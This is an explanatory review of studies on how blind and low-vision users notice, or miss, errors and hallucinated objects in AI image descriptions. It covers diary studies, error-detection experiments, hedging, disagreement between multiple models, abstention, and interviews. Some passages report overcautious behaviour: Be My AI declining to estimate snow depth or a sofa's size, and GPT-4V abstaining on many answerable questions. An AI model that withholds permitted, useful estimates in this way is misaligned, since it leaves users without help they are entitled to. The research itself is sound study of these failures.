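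The errors included wrong addresses, cooking times and medicine doses, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg. Both doses are equally plausible, so the user has no reason to doubt either. These mistakes are serious, but they don't involve invented objects.

That leaves 68 false answers to other questions, about 12 per cent of the answerable total. Invented objects account for roughly that share at most, and probably much less, because the 68 also include wrong names, colours and positions, which Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues don't count separately. In their closest example to an invented object, P7 asked how to change a printer cartridge and GPT-4o falsely claimed that the printer had braille markings. P7 challenged the claim. Braille is unusually easy to check, since a user can feel for it if the machine is within reach.

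In another 104 questions, participants asked the app to confirm something, such as whether there was any orange juice. It answered 68.3 per cent of these correctly. A false "yes" to the orange juice question would be an object hallucination and a false "no" would be an omission, but the published figures combine the two. In one reported false "no", P11 asked whether there was blue mould on his cheese and the app said that none was visible, but a friend nearby could see it.

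Participants asked 21 questions about where something was. The paper gives an error rate of 31.8 per cent for these, which would fit seven errors in 22 questions, so one of the counts is probably slightly wrong. With so few questions, the true rate could be from about 16 to 53 per cent. The errors were often about how objects were positioned relative to each other, such as whether a box was leaning against a wall. Participants were dissatisfied with a fifth of the entries in which they wanted to find an object, one of the highest shares for any goal.

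### Asking more than one question

A user who asks several questions is more likely to hear at least one false answer. If r is the error rate and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n answers is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

An error rate of 22.2 per cent is two in nine, so the chance of at least one error in five answers is 1 − (7/9)⁵, or about 72 per cent. The table applies the same formula to first descriptions and to questions about text.

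| Number heard | Faulty first description (%) | False answer, any question (%) | False answer, text question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 22 | 35 |
| 2 | 16 | 40 | 57 |
| 3 | 23 | 53 | 72 |
| 5 | 35 | 72 | 88 |
| 10 | 57 | 92 | 99 |

These rates count abstentions and failures as error-free. When only actual answers are counted, the error rate is 26.1 per cent, and the chance of at least one error in five answers rises to 78 per cent.

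Errors within one conversation are probably not independent. The questions usually concern the same photo, and VisionPal sent the whole chat history to the model each time, so one blurred label or early mistake could lead to several wrong answers. When errors cluster, fewer conversations contain them, but each affected conversation contains more. The calculation is better suited to five questions about five different photos. Participants asked just over two questions a day on average, so five questions would take them a little over two days.

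Someone using live video in a kitchen today might hear more errors because moving frames blur, or fewer because it is easy to try another angle. The researchers kept descriptions short partly to encourage questions, and the one-sentence prompt probably moved errors from the first description to the answers. A product that describes a room at length would make some of the same mistakes before the user asked anything.

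The study also used an old model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and GPT-5 has since done better on questions about blind people's own videos. But even if a newer model halved the error rate, there would still be a 45 per cent chance of at least one error in five answers.

### Comparing the trust ratings

Participants rated their trust in VisionPal at 3.76 out of 5 on average, close to "trustworthy". To compare this with the earlier study's 2.43 out of 4, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues converted it to a four-point scale. They stretched one scale to fit the other:

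1 + (3.76 − 1) × 3/4 = 3.07.

This conversion doesn't match the labels on the two scales. A 3 on the older scale meant "somewhat", so the conversion turns an average close to "trustworthy" into one close to "somewhat". Matching the labels instead would give a figure higher than 3.07. Trust rose by either method, but the exact size of the increase is unclear.

The ratings may also mean different things. Gonzalez and colleagues intended their scale to measure willingness to act on a description, which is closer to reliance than to trust. They left out a neutral option to make people lean one way or the other. But the question asked only how much participants trusted the description, so they may not have had any action in mind.

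In the later study, participants rated their trust in "the information provided" after the whole exchange. That single rating covered both the first description, which was probably right, and any answers that followed, which were wrong much more often, so it doesn't show whether participants trusted the answers less. The researchers had also told participants not to make critical decisions based only on the app. Some may have called it trustworthy while thinking only of low-stakes uses, such as checking the colour of a shirt.

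Even so, the trust ratings seem high given the number of errors. On average, each participant received about six answers containing false information and two first descriptions with a hallucination, but gave a trust rating of 1 or 2 only about once. Of the 446 complete entries, 26 (5.8 per cent) had such a rating.

Some of the errors belong to the 105 entries without a completed survey. If those entries had a typical share of the errors, about 99 of the 122 false answers came in entries with ratings. Some conversations also contained more than one false answer. Most false answers still probably came in entries rated at least "somewhat trustworthy". That label isn't a strong endorsement, and some users who chose it, in 150 entries, may have suspected something was wrong. The paper doesn't match ratings to errors entry by entry, which would have better tested whether trust was too high.

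All participants had used Seeing AI or Be My AI before, so they probably had some idea of what these apps get wrong. Beginners might trust a fluent answer more, or be warier of an unfamiliar tool. Participants also knew that researchers would read their entries, which may have affected what they photographed and how carefully they chose their ratings.

### At home, at work and on the move

About two-thirds of VisionPal use took place in homes, after the researchers adjusted for some people using it much more than others. People used it while cooking, checking food, sorting their belongings and looking for things. One man preparing to move house photographed his boxes and asked where a particular one was.

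The study reports trust and satisfaction by location, but not error rates, so it can't show whether GPT-4o was more accurate at home. Low trust ratings made up 11.7 per cent of entries from work and 7 per cent of those from transit. Both are above the overall 5.8 per cent, so the combined share for the remaining places, mostly homes, was below it.

One possible reason is that travel soon exposes a mistake. The app gave P5 the wrong seat number on a plane, and he found out during the confusion of boarding. He gave that entry the lowest possible satisfaction score. At home, a user may never learn that the app misread the oven temperature in a recipe. People also used the app for different tasks in different places, so the location itself may have had little effect.

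Home use is a poor test of how people respond when an app describes furniture that isn't there. People know their own living rooms, so they can dismiss an invented chair without getting up to check, which a visitor to an unfamiliar office can't do. The diaries are therefore more informative about misread packets than about invented chairs in unfamiliar offices.

Trust also varied with users' goals. When they were trying to understand a scene, more than 87.5 per cent of their ratings were "trustworthy" or higher, compared with about 61 per cent of all ratings. Their trust may have been justified, because the first descriptions were usually accurate, but users also have little reason to check a scene description. Only about 4 per cent of entries had this goal, so the difference is suggestive at best.

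### Finding out about a mistake

Users typically gave low trust ratings when the app was wrong and they checked the answer right away, by acting on it or by asking a sighted person. P10, who wanted to turn down the music in a car, gave a low rating after the app described the wrong position for the button on the stereo. P11 also gave a low rating, after a friend saw the mould on P11's cheese. If P11 had been alone, he might have eaten the cheese and rated the answer as trustworthy.

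The diaries suggest that errors lower users' trust, at least in the answer at hand, only when users discover them. The diaries can't show what share of errors users discover, because measuring that requires an experiment in which the researchers know about each error in advance.

Good experiences can also lead users to check less. P12 gradually stopped cross-checking VisionPal's responses after they repeatedly proved accurate. This is sensible when an app is nearly always right, as VisionPal was in its first descriptions. But a user who learns to trust the descriptions may stop checking the answers too, and will then discover fewer of the errors that could correct the habit.

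A wrong answer could still be useful. P19 asked about the order of the buttons above his plane seat. The response was inaccurate, but it helped him begin to make sense of the panel, and he thought access to this kind of information could change people's lives. A user can value an app and be satisfied with it without believing all its answers.

### Long answers from Be My AI

*AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, 23 October 2026) reported on a University of Maryland study which found that Be My AI often gives blind users long answers instead of the specific information they need. The study is very probably *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which comes from the same university and reports the same problem with the same app.

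Eleven blind people first practised steering the app in a lab, such as by asking for less detail or telling it what they were trying to do. They then used it for ten days in their daily lives and submitted 363 conversations. In the median conversation, the user contributed 10 words and the app 160. Users couldn't ask a question until they had sent a photo and received a general description of it. Six participants considered this a serious limitation. One of them, P6, was looking for her keys in an unfamiliar room and had to get through a lot of information she didn't want.

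Long descriptions can also contain more invented objects, but the surroundings in this study would have made those relatively easy to notice. About 81 per cent of the conversations took place indoors and 88 per cent in familiar places, and participants were usually not in a hurry.

Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues classed 286 of the 363 conversations as short and, according to the users, successful. But a few participants accepted wrong answers, typically about text in complicated layouts, such as microwave control panels and washing machine knobs. They trusted the app because these answers were difficult to check.

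Others noticed a mistake because it conflicted with something they knew, or because the answer didn't work in practice. When Be My AI gave the expiry date on a bag of salad as February 2024, P10 knew the bag couldn't be that old. If the app had been wrong by only a few days, she would not have had that clue. Users could therefore trust an app more than its accuracy justifies if it makes only small, plausible errors.

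Be My AI was more cautious about distances and tended to avoid estimating measurements, even when P7 asked it to guess how deep the snow was. This spared users some false numbers but didn't help people who needed an estimate, such as P6, who wanted the size of a sofa to buy a cover for it.

Trust in the app could also keep people searching for a long time. P2 looked for ranch dressing in her refrigerator for ten rounds until she found it. "I knew that the app was correct," she said afterwards. The same trust would have kept her searching if the app had hallucinated the bottle.

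## Experiments on whether blind people notice errors and whether warnings help

Only a few experiments have tested whether blind and low-vision people notice errors known to the researchers, and most used systems older than today's VLMs. In the only one that gives a detection rate, participants caught about half the errors, and they felt almost as sure of the wrong answers they accepted as of the right ones. Other experiments tested possible remedies, such as hedged wording, several descriptions of the same picture, and models that sometimes decline to answer.

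### Explaining away a wrong caption

*Understanding Blind People’s Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2016) is an early study of blind people's trust in AI descriptions. Six blind people went through 14 tweets with picture captions from a Microsoft service that long predates VLMs. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out something important, and four were completely wrong. The researchers told participants that an algorithm had written the captions, that some would be wrong, and that opening phrases such as "I'm not really sure but I think" showed the algorithm's level of confidence.

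The participants still believed many of the wrong captions. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton urged her followers to prove that people who thought the country's best days were over were wrong. The photo showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption began with a warning that it was "not really confident" and described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. P3 decided that the skateboarder must be an old man, which would suit the message. Another tweet was about why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. The picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's David, but the caption described a person holding a tennis racquet. P2 suggested that the person might be a gay tennis player.

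P5 said he would understand if the racquet turned out to be a badminton racquet or even a beach ball. He allowed for a misidentified object, but not for a picture without any sports equipment. Someone who assumes that every named object is really there, even if misnamed, will have trouble recognizing a hallucinated one.

P3 said she trusted the captions only about half the time and always asked her daughter about a photo before sharing it. But she admitted that, despite this general scepticism, she would probably have believed that Clinton's photo showed a skateboarder and retweeted it.

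Six people are too few to show how common this is, and readers of a tweet have a reason to connect its words with the picture. But people can also invent explanations for a wrong description of a room. A visitor told that there is a bed in an office could decide that somebody there works nights.

### Fifteen products at home

Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, directly measured whether 12 blind and low-vision people noticed errors. They delivered 15 packaged products, including cans, bags of crisps and jars of herbs, to the participants' homes. Participants photographed each product with an app called URCam, heard a label such as "diet coke", and said whether it was right and how certain they were. They went through all 15 products twice, in a different order the second time.

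URCam is much simpler than a VLM. It uses InceptionV3, an image classifier from 2015, which the researchers trained further on 3,375 photos that blind people had taken of the same kinds of product. It could output only one of the 15 product names or "Don't know". One of the products was always in front of the camera, so URCam's errors were misidentified products, never invented objects.

The labels were right 76 per cent of the time. On average, participants noticed 49 per cent of the errors they encountered, but they varied so much that the true average for similar people could be from about 30 to 70 per cent. The table shows how each participant's trials turned out on average, ignoring small discrepancies in the published totals.

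| Label | Participant's judgement | Average number of trials | Certain or very certain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 21.83 | 90 |
| Wrong | Accepted | 3.67 | 84 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 3.17 | 76 |
| Right | Rejected | 0.83 | 40 |

Participants' certainty was a weak guide to whether a label was right. The labels they accepted and felt sure of were right about 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 79 per cent for those they accepted but felt unsure of. Someone who checked only the labels they doubted would have missed most of the errors.

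Participants didn't get better at noticing wrong labels with practice. They noticed 51 per cent of the errors in the first round and 46 per cent in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. They decided faster in the second round, taking 4.2 seconds instead of 6.8, but they were less certain, partly because the app sometimes gave the same product different names. P9 said that this made her unsure about trusting the app.

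Errors should have been easier to notice in the experiment than in ordinary life, because participants knew all 15 possible answers, held each product in their hands, and had nothing to do but judge the labels. When the app confused diced tomatoes with chicken broth, P12 could tell because the broth was more liquid. But a can of Coke feels the same as a can of Diet Coke. P10 recognized one mistake only when the app also identified a second can of sparkling water as apricot, since she knew that one of the two was mango.

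A chair on the far side of a room offers no such clues until the user reaches it. But the room's sounds, echoes and purpose can make some false objects implausible. It is unclear whether people would notice more or less than half of the hallucinated objects in a live description, but they would probably notice fewer of the plausible ones. They might not realize they were missing these, because eight of the 12 participants disagreed that finding errors was difficult.

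### How unnoticed errors inflate apparent accuracy

Suppose a live assistant gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and the user notices 10 of the errors. The assistant is 80 per cent accurate, but as far as the user can tell, it got 90 answers right. In general,

apparent accuracy = 100% − (error rate × share of errors noticed).

The table applies this to the same assistant with users who notice different shares of its 20 errors.

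| Share of errors noticed (%) | Errors noticed | Apparent accuracy (%) | True accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| 25 | 5 | 95 | 80 |
| 50 | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| 75 | 15 | 85 | 80 |
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 80 |

The URCam results fit this pattern. Participants accepted about 86 per cent of the labels, although only 76 per cent were correct. They also rejected a few correct labels, which narrowed the gap slightly.

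Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong and a user notices half of the errors. The other 90 answers all seem right to the user, who might act on them, but 10 of them, or one in nine, are wrong.

Better models don't necessarily close the gap between apparent and true accuracy. An update might remove eight of the 10 errors the user would have noticed, such as motorcycles in a lobby, but leave the plausible ones, such as chairs in offices. The assistant would then make 12 errors in 100 answers, and the user would notice two. True accuracy would rise from 80 to 88 per cent and apparent accuracy from 90 to 98, so the user would still overestimate the assistant by 10 points. The user would also have much less reason to check its answers, although about one in eight would be wrong.

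This calculation assumes that a user remembers every answer equally, but people don't. One frightening mistake on a staircase may outweigh 50 correct answers about groceries, and could push a user's trust below 80 per cent even though half the errors went unnoticed. A user could end up trusting the assistant too little about stairs and too much about furniture.

### Fluent answers to other people's photos

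Today's systems give sentences instead of labels. In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), 20 blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people judged answers to questions that blind people had asked about their own photos. The answers came from GPT-4V, an early version of Gemini, and human experts in describing images. Both models date from 2023, so they write fluently but are weaker than the models in current apps.

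Blind and low-vision participants rated how plausible each answer was, either with no other information or with a short description of the photo. They found answers from GPT-4V, Gemini and the experts all highly plausible, with an average rating of 0.84 on a scale that runs to 1. Sighted participants who could see the photos rated how correct the answers were, and gave Gemini significantly lower scores than GPT-4V or the experts because it had given wrong information. GPT-4V also scored higher than Gemini in an automatic comparison with reference answers, with 0.68 against 0.46 on the full set of 600 questions. That measure is rough, since it gave the experts only 0.60, but the difference between the models is large, and blind participants' plausibility ratings hardly reflected it.

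This isn't a pure test of whether blind people are more trusting, because plausibility and correctness are different questions. A wrong answer can be entirely plausible, and a careful judge without the photo should call it plausible. The participants were also judging strangers' photos, with no object to touch and no memory of where the picture came from. The result is still worrying because people using a product are often in much the same position when they ask about something across the room.

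Participants' explanations suggest that they judged answers by their detail and apparent confidence instead of the photo. The detail in the answers from GPT-4V and the experts made them seem more correct, but these answers also often expressed uncertainty because of a poor photo, which lowered participants' trust. Participants trusted Gemini's direct answers despite their brevity. Both clues can mislead, because extra details give a model more chances to invent something, and a model that never expresses doubt may be failing to account for blur.

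### Errors that are obvious only to people who can see

Sighted people miss hallucinations too. *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 40 sighted volunteers looked at pictures with short AI-written statements. Some statements contained one wrong word, and the volunteers had 15 seconds to find it. Five people judged each statement. The researchers called an error obvious if at least four of them found it, and elusive if two or fewer did, or if three did but typically needed more than 12 seconds.

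The final collection has 351 obvious errors and 219 elusive ones. These counts don't show how common each kind of error is in ordinary use, because the researchers told the model to speculate boldly so that it would make mistakes. All five volunteers noticed when a statement wrongly described a sky as cloudless, but only one noticed when a statement wrongly called a boat wooden. The typical response to the boat statement took 2.3 seconds, so most of the volunteers evidently accepted it without looking closely.

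Pang and colleagues class invented objects as obvious errors, along with other clear conflicts between the description and the scene. They usually class wrong materials and fine details as elusive. For blind people, the order of difficulty may be nearly reversed. A blind passenger can feel what the side of a boat is made of but can't look across the deck to check whether a bench is there. The researchers' technique for adjusting a model can target either kind of error. A company that used these categories to decide which errors mattered most in an app for blind people might concentrate on wrong materials and leave in the invented bench, assuming anyone would notice it.

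### Stressing the chance of error

In their second experiment, MacLeod and colleagues tested whether better wording could make people more sceptical. They recruited 100 blind and visually impaired Twitter users online and gave them all the same ten computer-written captions, each attached to a tweet. Each person heard one of four kinds of confidence statement.

| | In words | As a number |
|---|---|---|
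| Stresses being right | I'm really confident that's a cat | There's an 80% chance that's a cat |
| Stresses being wrong | There's a small chance I could be wrong, but I think that's a cat | There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat |

The caption fitted the text well in four of the tweets and seemed out of place in another four, like the skateboarder in Clinton's tweet. The other two were in between. The researchers warned everyone that the captions might be inaccurate.

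Wording made no significant difference to overall trust in the captions, which averaged 3.9 out of 5. But people who heard about the chance of error trusted the out-of-place captions less, rating them 1.8 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.0 for everyone else. They also found those captions less helpful for understanding the picture, rating them 3.4 out of 5, compared with 3.8.

The effect is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The published statistics imply that the analysis treated about 400 ratings from 100 people as if each had come from a different person. One person's four ratings are likely to resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is greater than reported. The experiment also recorded only opinions, not whether anyone acted on a caption.

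A more important limit for hallucinated objects is that stressing the chance of error made people doubt only the captions that sounded out of place. All four of those were wrong, but so were some of the captions that fitted their tweets. One accompanied a tweet asking for wildlife photos and described a bear swimming, when the picture showed two otters floating on their backs. Stressing the chance of error didn't lower trust in the captions that fitted, and people found them slightly more helpful for understanding the picture, at 4.0 out of 5 instead of 3.8. An invented chair in an office would sound plausible, like the bear and unlike the skateboarder, so this wording probably wouldn't make people doubt it.

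The confidence statements were sometimes badly wrong. The captioning service gave 98 per cent confidence to a caption that described an alligator on a golf course as a horse on a green field. As a result, some participants in the group meant to hear about the chance of error were told there was no way the caption was wrong. Warnings based on a model's confidence can't help with errors that receive high confidence scores.

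### Showing where descriptions disagree

Modern commercial models often don't provide a usable confidence figure, so *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) used disagreement between descriptions instead. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each describe every picture three times, which gave nine descriptions per picture. These models are much closer to current ones than those in the other experiments, though all three have newer successors.

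The team's prototype presented the nine descriptions in three formats:

- A list gave all nine in full, and left the user to compare them.
- A variation-aware description merged them into one text and joined conflicting details with "or". In one example, a coffee table had a marble, glass or wood top.
- A variation summary sorted the content into points on which the models agreed, points on which they disagreed, and points that only one model mentioned. In one bedroom or living room, for instance, Claude described the main piece of furniture as a bed, while Gemini called it an armchair or couch.

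Users could also hear how much support each version of a detail had, as a percentage, in words such as "poorly supported", or as a count for each model.

Fifteen blind or low-vision people who already used AI descriptions took part over Zoom. The researchers chose nine difficult pictures, including blurred photos, charts, and rooms or outfits that called for an opinion. Each person judged three pictures from a single description, three from the list, and three from the other two formats together. They had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything that seemed incorrect, speculative or merely an opinion. They then rated how reliable the description seemed, from 1 to 7.

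| Measure | Single description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False claims correctly flagged, all participants | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims correctly flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

People flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the merged description and summary as with a single description. A smaller share of those flags was mistaken, so people weren't just becoming suspicious of everything. Leaving out matters of opinion and irrelevant comments, about 22 per cent of flags were mistaken for single descriptions, 20 per cent for the list and 13 per cent for the merged formats.

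However, the figure of 4.9 doesn't mean people became 4.9 times better at detecting errors, because nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and so more false claims to find. If one model calls a bottle shampoo and the other two call it cleaning fluid, the wrong answer is there to flag only because the user heard all three. The share of false claims that people caught in each format would be a fairer measure, but the study doesn't report it.

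The lower reliability ratings are also hard to interpret on their own. Before the experiment, participants rated AI descriptions in general at 4.56 out of 7. They then rated single descriptions of deliberately difficult pictures at 5.78, which suggests that they were less cautious about a particular description than about AI descriptions in general, much like P3 in the Twitter study. Hearing the disagreements lowered the rating to 3.93. Some drop was probably warranted for these pictures, but the researchers didn't compare the ratings with the accuracy of each description, so participants could have become too distrustful.

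Nearly all of the flags on multiple descriptions, 97 of 101 for the list and 112 of 118 for the merged formats, came from noticing an inconsistency, so the method is weakest when all the models make the same mistake. Suppose three models each describe the same 100 offices, none of which has a chair, and each model invents a chair in 10 of them. If the errors were independent, all three would invent a chair in the same office only about once in 1,000 offices. But models learn from similar material, and some scenes cause errors in several of them. If five of each model's 10 errors occur in the same five offices, the summary will list a nonexistent chair as a point of agreement in each of those offices. A user would then have more reason to believe in the chair than after a single description. P6 said she felt "pretty secure" about the points of agreement. Chen and colleagues didn't measure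 how often those points were false.

The summary lists an object that only one model mentions under unique mentions, together with real objects that the other models left out. In one living room in the study, only Gemini reported a television on a built-in shelf. Gemini might have hallucinated it or looked more closely at the shelf, and the user can't tell which from the summary. P11 had this problem with a map, when she flagged a correct statement about Romania because only some of the models had mentioned the country.

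### Declining to answer

A model can also avoid a false answer by saying it doesn't know. Huh and colleagues used 600 questions. The crowd workers who wrote short answers for the original collection had marked 230 of them as unanswerable, often because the photo was blurred or missed the object. The researchers tried six VLMs with their usual instructions, then told them to decide whether each question was answerable and to abstain if it wasn't. The table gives results for four of the models. The last two columns are calculations from the published rates.

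| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions, usual (%) | With the instruction (%) | Abstained on answerable questions, usual (%) | With the instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 82 | 88 | 26 | 36 |
| Gemini | 14 | 51 | 3 | 17 |
| LLaVA | 14 | 74 | 2 | 20 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 42 | 84 | 11 | 29 |

The instruction worked fairly well for Gemini, which abstained on about 85 more of the unanswerable questions and about 53 more of the answerable ones. GPT-4V was already cautious, so the instruction had less room to help. It abstained on about 14 more unanswerable questions but also on about 40 more answerable ones, so a user would have lost nearly three useful answers for each likely false one avoided.

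The true loss is probably a little smaller. The researchers counted an answer as an abstention if any sentence in it said that the model couldn't answer, but GPT-4V often added a tentative guess. A user who hears that the label is unreadable but that the jar probably holds pasta sauce still gets some information. It's also uncertain which questions were truly unanswerable, since the human experts answered 99 of the 230 in that group.

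The instruction also suits some hallucinations better than others. If a user asks what a sign says and there is no sign, the best reply is to correct the false premise by saying that no sign is visible, not to abstain. If a user asks for an overview of a room, there may be no single question to decline. The model would have to leave out any doubtful object, such as a chair that may not be there, and describe everything else.

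When a system declines to identify an object, the user loses time as well as information. URCam said "Don't know" when its confidence was low, and participants had to take new photos until it gave a label. This happened in about eight of each person's 30 trials, usually with about two such replies before a label. Participants most often responded by turning the product to show another side. That is a good strategy for a can of tomatoes, but it isn't possible with a hallway, and a user standing in the doorway may give up or walk in anyway. About a quarter of the labels URCam did give were still wrong.

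Blind and low-vision participants in the VizWiz experiment found GPT-4V's frequent remarks about blurred photos repetitive, except when a remark explained why the model couldn't answer. A response that declines to answer is therefore more useful if it gives a reason the user can act on, such as the camera pointing too low.

### A cue for each answer

A review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters* found that the major commercial visual assistive products don't tell users how reliable each output is and don't interrupt other speech to put hazards first, according to *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026), a news report of 5 December. The review proposes a design that adapts to the user's task.

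Companies give general warnings, such as Apple's advice not to rely on its descriptions for navigation. Because a general warning applies equally to every answer, it might lower a user's trust in all of them, including the true ones, without helping the user choose which to check. The participants in both Twitter experiments had heard such a warning, and many still believed the wrong captions.

A cue attached to each answer can do more, if it reflects the real chance of error. A check is worth making when

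chance of error × cost of a mistake > cost of the check.

The prototype that Zhao and colleagues tested against Doubao and Be My AI was wrong in 19 per cent of its hedged answers and 4 per cent of its other answers, or about 6 per cent overall. Suppose a check takes one minute and always reveals whether the answer is right, while acting on a false answer wastes ten minutes. Checking a hedged answer saves 1.9 minutes on average, which is more than the check takes, but checking a confident answer saves only 0.4 minutes. Without the cue, the user would know only the overall error rate and would expect a check to save 0.6 minutes, so they would sensibly check nothing and act on every error. If a mistake could cause a fall down a flight of stairs, they should check every answer, with or without the cue.

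Hedging can also make people trust the better source less. In the VizWiz experiment, it lowered trust in GPT-4V and the human experts, though both were more accurate than Gemini. Zhao and colleagues' prototype also hedged, but people trusted it more than the systems it was compared with. One likely reason is that it hedged selectively, and its users could find out within minutes whether a direction had been right. The VizWiz participants heard hedged answers about photos they hadn't taken and never learned which answers were true. A company that tests hedged answers only by asking people which ones they trust could therefore choose a model that hedges less but makes more errors.

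Hedges that a model adds for style are worse than none. In the study of varied descriptions, P12 wondered why a description said that a picture "appears to be" a baseball card and then named the team without hedging. P6 judged a chart description very reliable because it contained no words such as "perhaps", but it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. Once people learn to listen for hedges, they may assume that a description without them is accurate.

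Every cue also takes time to hear. GPT-4V's answers averaged 73 words and Gemini's 16, which take about 24 and 5 seconds to hear at an ordinary speaking rate of 180 words a minute, though many screen-reader users listen faster. The list of nine descriptions was far longer, and 13 of the 15 participants found that it gave them too much to process. Even the merged text could be hard to follow when it included counts. For example, the coffee table's top was marble in all three of GPT-4o's answers and two of Gemini's, glass in all three of Claude's, and wood in one of Gemini's. Eleven people preferred the short summary, and 14 of the 15 preferred some form of variation to a single description. For the support figures, five preferred counts for each model, four preferred percentages, four wanted no figures, and two preferred words, which others found ambiguous.

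These participants sat at home and had up to four minutes for each picture, whereas someone walking through a building has a few seconds and must keep listening for footsteps and doors. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no time to read out disagreements during live video. They suggest signalling doubt without adding words, by using a higher pitch, a softer tone or a questioning intonation. ChatGPT's live voice, by contrast, stayed just as cheerful after it had sent people the wrong way. The team didn't test the idea, and users would have to learn what the tone meant and hear it in a noisy corridor.

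## Interviews and surveys on when blind people rely on a description

Because most products don't show how reliable each answer is, users have to decide for themselves what to believe. Adnin and Das (2024) found that blind people who use generative AI decide whether to check an answer based on factors including the context, the stakes, how easily they can verify it and how believable it is. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it works badly for hallucinated objects. If a description invents a chair on the far side of an office, the claim is hard to verify, easy to believe and apparently unimportant, so most people would not check it.

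### The people the researchers asked

*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how blind people check descriptions. The researchers interviewed 26 people in the United States in September and October 2023, 25 of whom were totally blind or could perceive only light. Before the interview, they asked each person for three examples of AI output, covering high, uncertain and low confidence in its accuracy. All 26 used Seeing AI and only seven used Be My AI, which was then new, so much of this evidence concerns older tools.

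For *Beyond Visual Perception*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 users of Be My AI, ten blind and four with low vision. The participants used the app from once a week to three or four times a day. The researchers also analysed 50 of the app's descriptions, 22 from four of the participants and 28 from public posts published between September 2023 and March 2024.

Two studies from 2026 asked directly about trust. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues interviewed their 11 participants after the ten-day diary about particular conversations with Be My AI. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, interviewed six screen-reader users about identifying an object and making a decision with an AI system's help. Those six interviews can provide good examples, but the sample is too small to show how common the participants' experiences are.

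The largest survey comes from the American Foundation for the Blind. Between July and October 2025, 1,735 American adults who used AI, 1,070 of them disabled, answered questions online, by phone or in sign language (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Quagmire*). Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, then analysed the answers of 622 people who used AI to describe pictures or read text aloud, 290 of whom were blind or had low vision.

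Most of the experiences in these studies involved photos, which a user can save and show to someone later. After a live description, the user has nothing to show unless the app keeps the video.

### Touch

Users can quickly check a description by touch when they are holding the object. One person interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues had an app describe a packet as possibly an ice pop or an ice cream bar, but could feel three corn cobs under the cellophane. Another heard a shirt described as light blue but knew from the material that it was probably the lavender one. Both people had handled the object before, and the errors they caught were wrong descriptions of real objects.

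Checking a claim about the rest of the room takes far more work. Someone standing still with a reach of 70 centimetres in every direction can check about 1.5 square metres, or 8 per cent of a four-by-five-metre room. A cane extends this area, but not to the whole room.

In one of the clearest cases of a hallucinated object in the interviews, Be My AI reported an object behind a participant in the study by Xie and colleagues. She investigated and found nothing, then asked a sighted person, who confirmed that the picture showed nothing behind her.

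Touch also supplies details that a description leaves out. Another participant complained that Be My AI mentioned stairs ahead without saying how far away they were or whether they went up or down. She could learn this with a cane or a guide dog, but only once she was close to the stairs.

Liu, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can*, built a system that lets people check some spoken claims by touch. It turns a laptop's trackpad into a map of an outdoor place. The trackpad vibrates when the user's finger is on a building, and an AI assistant answers questions about the map. Fourteen blind and low-vision people tried it, and some checked the assistant's directions by moving a finger from one building to another. The method needs an existing map, which nobody keeps for things like the chairs in an ordinary office.

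### Hearing

Alharbi and colleagues report that one person shakes cans to tell beans from corn or tomatoes by the sound. Hearing can also improve the description. A man in the study by Xie and colleagues listened for where a dropped object landed and pointed the camera there, which gave Be My AI a better view.

These checks take little effort, but they only work for things that make a noise, so they can't reveal whether a room contains a chair. Listening to an assistant also makes it harder to hear anything else. One participant interviewed by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues wouldn't use Be My AI in the street because it would take her attention away from her surroundings.

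### Knowing the place already

Blind people's best protection against invented objects is knowing a place well, because they can then rule the objects out without searching for them. One person interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues used Be My AI in a familiar bar, and it described brands that the bar didn't sell. The participant guessed that when the app detected one bottle of tequila, it inferred that there must be another beside it, and made up a label if it couldn't read one. This guess is close to a description of a language prior. A woman interviewed by Xie and colleagues similarly knew her home well enough to reject objects that Be My AI described next to her dogs.

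Many users experiment in familiar, low-risk places to learn what an app gets wrong. Participants recommended this to beginners, and one advised them to play with the apps without relying on them. The advice is good but has two weaknesses. People learn most about an app's accuracy in the places where they least need the app, and what they learn can go out of date, since an updated model may have different faults. *Everyday Uncertainty* (Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of 20 blind screen-reader users, lists constantly changing capabilities among the problems with generative AI, alongside errors and hallucinations.

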